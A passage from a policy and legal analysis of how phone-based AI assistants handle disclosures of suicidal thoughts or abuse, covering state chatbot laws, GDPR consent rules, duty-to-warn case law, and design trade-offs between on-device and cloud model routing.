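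Neither exclusion fits a phone assistant well. A phone isn't a stand-alone speaker, and people who talk to an assistant about their marriage aren't using it only for productivity. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks California's definition may cover multipurpose assistants even if companionship isn't their main purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of a later bill, *AB 1988* (2026), names ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose models that can be companion chatbots. A court may disagree with the committee, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects continued uncertainty about such products. But Siri AI saves conversations and lets users continue them, so Apple would be taking a risk by assuming the law doesn't apply.

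New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), this includes only systems that remember earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, and a system must do all three to qualify. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A phone assistant that waits for requests probably falls outside the law. An industry group that opposed the later California bill asked legislators there to adopt New York's definition instead.

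### Can the phone run the required protocol by itself?

SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. New York's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts, as well as a referral to a service such as 988.

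Neither law specifies where the detector must run, or requires the operator to store conversations or have a person read them. A guard model on the phone and a stored crisis line number could therefore satisfy the central requirement of both laws.

Neither law sets a minimum recall for the detector. A New York court might still doubt that a provider's efforts were reasonable if it relied on a local model that missed half of all crises when it had a much better one on its servers. Under both laws, the duty also depends on what the user expresses. Someone who scatters hints of a crisis among requests for recipes may never trigger it, even though models miss such conversations most often.

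California's reporting rule is harder for a purely local assistant to meet. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, without including any personal information. The first report would apparently cover 2026, so operators should already be counting. A phone that sends nothing to its maker can't contribute to the count. If phones instead sent answers with random noise added, the operator could only estimate the total.

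Secret sharing could produce the exact total. Each phone would split its count into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two organisations. Each organisation would add up the parts it received, and the two sums together would reveal only the total. Phones with no referrals would have to report too, because otherwise reporting would reveal that a phone had made at least one.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

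### Stricter rules for children from July 2027

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

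*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires an operator to take at least one of two steps if it determines that a child faces a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. Unless it would risk serious harm to the child, the operator can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and must then tell the child it has done so. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline. The phone can provide that connection, so a local assistant can comply without telling a parent or the provider, and without guessing whether the parent is the person the child fears.

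Operators must either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. If an operator chose the second option, adults would get the same crisis protocol as children.

The law requires a chatbot's long-term memory to be off by default for children, except for information needed to keep the child safe. So a phone could still store a safety summary.

Adam's Law also requires an operator to preserve relevant records, including conversations, for at least three years. This duty applies once the operator has notified a parent under the crisis protocol, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chatbot's conversations. The operator must then also notify a parent if it can and hasn't already done so, and this requirement has no exception for a dangerous parent.

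A provider that can't read messages will rarely know enough to trigger this duty. But a grieving parent might tell it about their child's death. The law doesn't make clear whether the provider would then have to preserve a history that exists only on the child's phone.

### Other state laws

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All of these laws require a referral to crisis resources, and those in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover harm to others or imminent violence. Most exempt virtual assistants and other systems whose main purpose isn't companionship. MultiState says comprehensive federal legislation has stalled.

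Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's covers eating disorders as well and allows automated responses. Oregon's will require further intervention, based on clinical best practice, for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but Gluck notes that it doesn't define what that intervention must be. Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since 1 July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

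### When does sending the message need consent?

An assistant can refer a user to a crisis line without sending any data off the phone. Privacy law matters much more once the assistant sends the disclosure elsewhere, especially in the European Union.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about a person's health. The night-time message clearly qualifies, and the label "possibly suicidal" probably does too. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even when the customer might be buying them for someone else. By similar reasoning, the GDPR could give the same protection to a user whom a detector flagged by mistake.

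To process health data, a company needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. Article 6 can cover processing needed to provide a service the user asked for, but Article 9 has no equivalent exception. Its health care exception requires the data to be handled by, or under the responsibility of, someone bound by professional secrecy. A general assistant will therefore usually need the user's explicit consent before it sends a health disclosure to the cloud.

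The provider could ask for this consent when the user sets up the phone, so that nobody has to read a consent form during a crisis. The request would have to mention health information and the server plainly, and the user would have to be able to withdraw consent later. PCC needs consent too, because running a message through a server counts as processing even if nobody can read it and the server deletes it seconds later.

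The GDPR also requires data minimisation, meaning that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. This supports replacing the names of the employer and psychiatrist before the message leaves the phone, but the requirement that data be adequate is a good argument for leaving the earlier suicide attempt in. The legal case for sending anything also depends on the quality of the on-device model, because the company would struggle to justify sending the message if that model could answer just as well.

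US rules vary more. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it doesn't normally apply to a phone assistant. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers many companies that HIPAA doesn't, and it protects health information that a company infers as well as what a user writes. The act requires consent to collect this information unless collecting it is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested.

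Answering a user's message probably meets that test. A separate danger check is less certain to meet it, because the user didn't ask for one. Washington's chatbot law will strengthen the company's case from January, when it will bar operators from offering companion chatbots without danger detection. Storing the resulting label for other uses, or passing it to a relative, would be much harder to defend without the user's consent.

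California's general privacy law relies more on notice and opt-outs. Adults can limit what a company does with sensitive information, but the company doesn't need their consent before using a server to answer them.

### Does an emergency change the answer?

EU law allows a company to process health data without consent only in a few cases. Under Article 9, one such case is when processing is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", essentially their life or physical safety, and the person whose data it is is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. The adult writing at one in the morning can read a question and answer it, and being suicidal doesn't automatically make someone legally incapable. The phone therefore still needs their consent to escalate the message.

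If the same person wrote that they had hurt themselves and then stopped responding, the exception would probably apply, and the provider could share what the emergency services needed to know. A threat against someone else usually isn't health data by itself, so the provider needs only an ordinary legal ground, and Article 6's version of vital interests doesn't require incapacity.

In Germany, online services that rely on consent generally need a parent's permission for users under 16. If that rule applied to the cloud model, a child whose father abused her might need a parent's permission to send it her disclosure. The GDPR's preamble says parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child, but a general phone assistant may not count as such a service.

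Washington's act contains no general exception for a life in danger. HIPAA allows clinicians to disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, so it can be more flexible in an emergency than the law covering the assistant.

### Why a therapist may have to warn someone and an assistant need not

A therapist's duty to warn comes from the relationship with the patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A later state law limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

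Californian courts have been more reluctant to impose a duty in suicide cases. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court refused to extend the duty to warn to a psychiatrist who hadn't told a patient's parents that she was suicidal. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. An assistant's provider resembles the pastors more than the psychiatrist, since it has no licence or clinical relationship with the user. A court could still treat the provider differently from the pastors, because it designs the assistant's replies and may profit from the trust they create.

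Laws on reporting child abuse mostly apply to people in particular jobs. California's list includes teachers, doctors and clergy, but not phone assistants or the companies that make them. A psychologist hired by a company to review conversations might have to report what they read. Some states go further. Texas, for example, requires anyone who suspects child abuse to report it.

A federal law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse images, or certain other sexual crimes against children, to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The law doesn't require services to search for such material, and a child's message that her father hits her wouldn't by itself have to be reported under it.

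The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader reporting rule for hosting services, which store information for their users. A host must tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It isn't settled which AI assistants count as hosts, but one that keeps readable chat histories seems more likely to qualify than one whose server deletes every request. Even for a host, the rule covers only suspected crimes that the provider knows about, and suicide is not a crime in Germany.

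Lawsuits may change the law in the US. Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death and asked the court, among other things, to make the company tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are closer to the *Tarasoff* question, because OpenAI's staff had considered telling the police about the shooter. If a court based a duty on what those employees knew, the ruling would not easily extend to a provider whose staff can't read messages, and it could give companies a reason to know less about what users say.

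A California bill, AB 1988, would go much further than the laws now in force. The chatbot would warn a user who expressed a credible intent or desire to harm themselves or others. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop responding until a human moderator had read the statement in context and decided what to do. The operator's policy could include notifying contacts or the authorities. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) lists the bill as in progress, with its last recorded step in the Senate in May 2026.

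### The night-time message in California and Germany

The table shows the duties the assistant's provider would have in December 2026 if the adult sent the same message in each place and the assistant counted as a companion chatbot in California.

| Duty | California | Germany | Can the phone meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | Yes, in order to make referrals | No specific duty | Yes, if its detector is good enough |
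| Show crisis resources | Yes | No specific duty | Yes |
| Tell the authorities | No | No | No duty to meet |
| Protect the data | Give notice, and let the user limit some uses | Get explicit consent to escalate, and send only what is needed | Yes, because nothing is sent |
| Keep records | An annual count of referrals | No duty to keep the message, and a duty to delete data no longer needed | Not entirely, as the provider needs the count |

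In California, the phone must refer the adult to a crisis service, and the provider may then use the cloud model without asking permission. In Germany, the provider may use the cloud model only if the adult has explicitly agreed. The German phone may still show a helpline such as TelefonSeelsorge, and it should do so even if the adult refuses to let the message leave the device.

German criminal law also places duties on individuals. Failing to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident or emergency can be an offence, which could matter to an employee who read the message and realised that the writer was in immediate danger. Courts have disagreed about how far this offence covers suicide. A separate duty to report planned crimes covers murder but not suicide. An employee who never learns of the message has neither duty.

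### Which rules really contradict each other?

Most of the apparent conflict between these laws disappears if the phone detects the danger and shows the crisis line itself. This can meet the referral duties in California and New York without the cloud processing that requires a German user's explicit consent. The phone can then ask separately whether the user wants an answer from a stronger model. The conflict returns if the local detector isn't good enough to count as reasonable and the user refuses to let a server check the message. The provider would then have to improve the detector or stop offering the chatbot to that user.

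AB 1988 would create a conflict that a local protocol couldn't resolve, because a moderator can't review a message that the provider has promised nobody can read. The phone could prompt the user to share the conversation, but someone who refused would remain locked out of the chatbot while in crisis.

Rules on keeping and deleting records can also contradict each other, at least on paper. Washington's My Health My Data Act lets people demand that a company delete their health data, and it lists no exception for records that another state requires the company to keep. The act protects Washington residents and anyone whose data a company collects in Washington, and it counts processing as collecting. If a Californian teenager's disclosure passed through a data centre near Seattle, Adam's Law could require the company to keep the conversation for three years while the Washington act entitled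 the teenager to have it deleted. A provider could usually avoid this conflict by connecting the teenager to 988 from the phone and leaving no copy on a server.

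## Who should choose the route, and what should the default be?

The laws on crisis referrals leave phone makers largely free to decide which model answers a disclosure and whether to ask the user first. Companies and researchers have defended four approaches, which most products mix: keeping the message on the device, using the strongest model, sending anything difficult to a private cloud, and letting the user decide.

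### Four positions

Bandara and colleagues take the strictest device-first position, recommending local processing for all psychiatric work. Apple takes a looser one, running its models entirely on the device "when possible". The best reason for this approach is that it leaves no cloud copy for anyone to leak, demand or reuse. It works worst for someone who only hints at danger, because a small model may miss the hint and no other model will see it.

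In 2025, OpenAI decided to send conversations showing acute distress to a stronger reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. The best argument for this is that a person in crisis may not seek help again and is badly placed to compare models. The approach fails people who have a lot to lose from a record, such as a soldier or a parent in a custody dispute, because they may stop writing once they learn where their messages go. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was developing features to keep conversations private even from its own employees, except that threats to someone's life might still go to human reviewers. Privacy would therefore be weakest for the crisis messages at issue here.

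Apple also defends a private cloud for difficult requests. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, as saying that requests are "never accessible to anyone". If that is nearly true, the user gets a better model with little loss of privacy, and false alarms do little harm. The approach works worst when somebody else needs to act, because nobody at Apple can read the message or find the writer. It also helps with a disclosure only if the router treats dangerous situations as difficult requests, which Apple has not said it does. Some users won't have the option, because Apple said when it announced Siri AI that the assistant would not initially be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, or on any device in China.

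Samsung advertises that owners of its Galaxy phones can choose whether AI processing happens on the device or in the cloud. The best reason to let users choose is that only they know who they are hiding from. A router can't reliably distinguish the adult who writes at one in the morning and fears an employer from the woman who fears a husband who searches her phone.

Samsung's main control is a single switch, "Process data only on device". 9to5Google found that summarising depends heavily on the cloud, so someone who wants long emails summarised has to leave the switch off and accept cloud processing for more private things too. The switch also covers only Samsung's own features, as SlashGear's *Samsung Users* points out, so the Gemini and ChatGPT apps still use the cloud. User choice works worst for people who have never opened the settings, because they get the default the company chose.

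### Asking each time

Siri has long asked users before passing a request to ChatGPT. In the version before Siri AI, it analysed each request and asked only when it determined that ChatGPT might have useful results, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. Users could turn the question off and let Siri send requests automatically.

Siri AI is stricter. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* explains that Siri AI users can't turn off confirmation and must explicitly ask Siri to use ChatGPT. This protects people from sending something by accident, but a person in crisis is unlikely to think to ask for another company's model.

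Few people agreeing to use ChatGPT late at night would work out how their data will be handled, which also depends on whether they have signed in to a ChatGPT account. If they use it without an account, OpenAI must not train models on the request, or store it unless the law requires it, according to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*. If they have signed in, their account settings and OpenAI's ordinary data policies apply, and the request may be saved in their ChatGPT history. In both cases OpenAI receives their general location.

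Apple does not describe any such question before a request goes to PCC. Users can see afterwards what the phone sent, but Apple says they have to turn on the log themselves. (Anyone else who can unlock the phone could presumably read or export it too.)

When the phone detects danger in a conversation, it should show the crisis line and a reply from the on-device model first, then ask underneath whether to send the message to a stronger model. Suppose, with invented figures, that it asks this in 100 conversations, and 60 users agree, 25 refuse and 15 put the phone down. The reason to ask is that the 25 can keep their messages on the phone. If the question appeared in place of an answer, the 15 would get nothing, but with the crisis line above it, they would still have seen where to find help.

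The question should also be short, but unlike "Use the cloud?", it should specify who runs the server, whether anyone can read the message and whether any person will be told about it.

### Switching without asking

In September 2025, many ChatGPT users discovered that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users could not disable the switching and that it wasn't clear when it happened. Many of those complaining paid for ChatGPT and wanted to keep the model they had picked. Nield compares their complaint to having parental controls locked on in a house without children. One user wrote that adults deserved to choose a model that suited their own "risk tolerance", and objected to "silent overrides".

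Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI was testing a safety routing system for sensitive and emotional topics, which worked message by message, and that any switch between models was temporary. He also said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

This explains the system but doesn't answer the objection. Someone in distress is unlikely to ask which model is answering, and anyone who did ask still couldn't refuse the switch. The Decoder also noted that the routing had grown in scope. OpenAI first presented it as a safeguard for acute distress, but Turley described it as covering any sensitive or emotional topic. A wider trigger reaches more people in danger, but it also overrides the choice of many more people who are only sad or writing a story.

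The complaints came from people who were angry enough to post, so they don't show what most users or people in crisis thought. They also concerned autonomy more than privacy, because OpenAI's servers ran both models. A phone that silently switched to a cloud model would add a privacy objection, since it would send the message from the user's own device to someone else's computer.

In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive requests to a reasoning model, partly because OpenAI considered its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, better equipped to handle them. A phone maker could end the dispute over routing in the same way if its on-device model became good enough, though a model with 3 billion parameters would need to improve much more.

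Companies can also switch models openly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when its classifiers flag a request, for instance about offensive hacking, another model answers, the user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with that model's name. Users can turn automatic switching off in advance. The details don't transfer, because these requests concern misuse rather than distress and the replacement model is less capable. For example, if the user has turned switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, which would be a terrible response to a disclosure of distress. But the notice and the advance setting would work just as well on a phone.

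A notice should name the model that replied and leave out the reason for the routing. If the saved history labels a reply "crisis model", a partner who scrolls through it learns the subject without reading the conversation.

### Choosing in advance

Some people with severe mental illness write advance directives while they are well, stating what treatment they would want in a crisis. An assistant could offer something similar during setup. It should ask separately whether the user agrees to using a stronger model for a better answer, checking for signs of danger, and telling a person, since someone might want the stronger model but refuse any check that stores a label about them.

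Asking people to choose a route in advance has predictable problems. Many will skip the questions because they can't imagine needing the answers. The person who sets up the phone and answers them could also be an abuser who bought it. The phone should repeat the questions occasionally, since circumstances change. It should also let the user override the setting for a single message, in either direction, without opening a menu.

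People who skip the questions still need a default, and it should depend on the kind of cloud. If a private cloud keeps nothing and outsiders can check its software, the most defensible default seems to be to send flagged messages there, show the user a notice, and alert no one else. The exposure is small and the reply may be much better. If the server keeps ordinary records, the phone should answer locally and ask before sending the message to the cloud. It should also ask where the law requires explicit consent, as in the EU. Alerts to another person should be off until an adult user turns them on.

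### Should teenagers have a different default?

Altman puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, while treating adults "like adults". In a safety blueprint for Japan, OpenAI called on all AI companies to give teenagers' safety the same priority. Altman also wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

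OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) points to differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses and regulate emotions. These are good reasons to give teenagers the stronger model and the danger check by default, and to make both harder to switch off. Alerting an abusive parent is still dangerous, so the assistant should first offer a helpline and a choice of which adult to tell.

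Setting different defaults for minors requires the assistant to know who is a minor, and finding out uses personal data. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. It can override the date of birth the user gave. The prediction can also change, so ChatGPT may start treating an adult as a teenager.

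Such mistakes could be common even with a good classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the classifier identifies 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors (all invented figures). It would place 90 minors and 45 adults in the teenage version, so a third of that version's users would be adults. Ten minors would remain in the adult version. OpenAI chooses to err towards treating adults as minors by applying the safer version when it is unsure.

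An adult can correct the mistake by sending a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Altman called asking for ID a privacy compromise worth making. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for not using plain terms such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition" to describe the process. If OpenAI applied Altman's plan as he worded it, a wrong guess about the age of the adult who writes at night could lead the company to contact that person's parents or the police.

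A phone maker could take a less intrusive approach by having the phone send the assistant only whether the account belongs to a minor, without analyzing what anyone writes. Apple asks for extra proof of age where the law requires it, and stores the date, the method and the country or region but not the document itself. This approach would suit a stateless server, which can't build up the record of habits that age prediction needs, but it would miss a teenager who uses a parent's tablet.

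Much of the problem goes away if adults and minors get the same local protections and the same offer of a stronger model. Age then matters mainly for deciding who can switch these off and whether anyone else is told.

### What the phone must do alone

Designers need to plan for times when the user refuses the cloud, has no connection or has used up a daily limit. For example, turning on local processing with Samsung's switch disables email summaries, and it would also disable a danger check that runs only on a server.

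The phone must at least recognise plain danger, such as an explicit wish to die, an injury that has already happened or a threat from someone in the next room. Small models miss many hints, so a minimum standard can require very high recall only on direct statements, tested in every language the assistant supports with the network switched off.

The default must also avoid giving harmful help. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, explains that guardrails on the device block harmful text in the input and output, and the app then receives an error. Apple advises developers to tell the user that the app can't process the request, perhaps with a simple alert, or to offer other things to do. If the feature runs without the user asking, developers can ignore the error.

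The talk doesn't mention crisis lines, and its advice could fail badly when a user discloses self-harm or abuse. If the guardrail wrongly flagged the night-time message as harmful content, the adult might see only a notice that the app couldn't help. An error caused by such a message should always open the screen with crisis resources. Blocking harmful content also isn't enough to avoid harm, because advice that a guardrail allows, such as changing passwords at once, can still endanger an abused woman.

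The phone must load the resources on that screen from storage rather than have the model generate them. Apple warns developers not to rely on its 3-billion-parameter model for facts, citing a list of bagels in which the model described a plain bagel as covered in toppings. A wrong digit in a helpline number would be far worse. The phone should store checked numbers for each country and update them whenever it is online. A phone without mobile data can often still make calls, so the screen should offer a call as well as any online chat. If there is no signal at all, the screen can show text written by clinicians, or a safety plan the user wrote earlier, and suggest going to someone nearby.

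If a user refuses the cloud, the local help should not get worse, and the phone should not keep prompting them to use it. The phone also should not save the message and send it when the connection returns, because by then the crisis may have passed or somebody else may be holding the phone.

### The four positions in four cases

The table assumes that the phone meets this minimum under every position.

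| Case | Device first | Stronger model first | Private cloud | User choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult has suicidal thoughts | The employer is least likely to find out, but the reply may be weak | The reply is probably better, but an ordinary server may keep a record | The reply is probably better and the server keeps nothing, if the router treats danger as difficult | The phone follows the advance choice, or helps locally and asks |
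| A teenager has suicidal thoughts | No company learns of it, but the phone may miss hints | The reply is probably better, and an alert could reach a helpful parent or a dangerous one | The reply is probably better, but only the phone can alert anyone | The teenager may switch protection off, or a parent may already have chosen |
| Someone reports abuse on a shared device | The abuser can read whatever the phone saves | The advice may be better, but the abuser can still read a saved copy | The abuser can still read a saved copy | The abuser may control the setting |
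| A user is offline | The assistant works as designed | The phone falls back on its small model | The phone falls back on its small model | The choice makes no difference until the connection returns |
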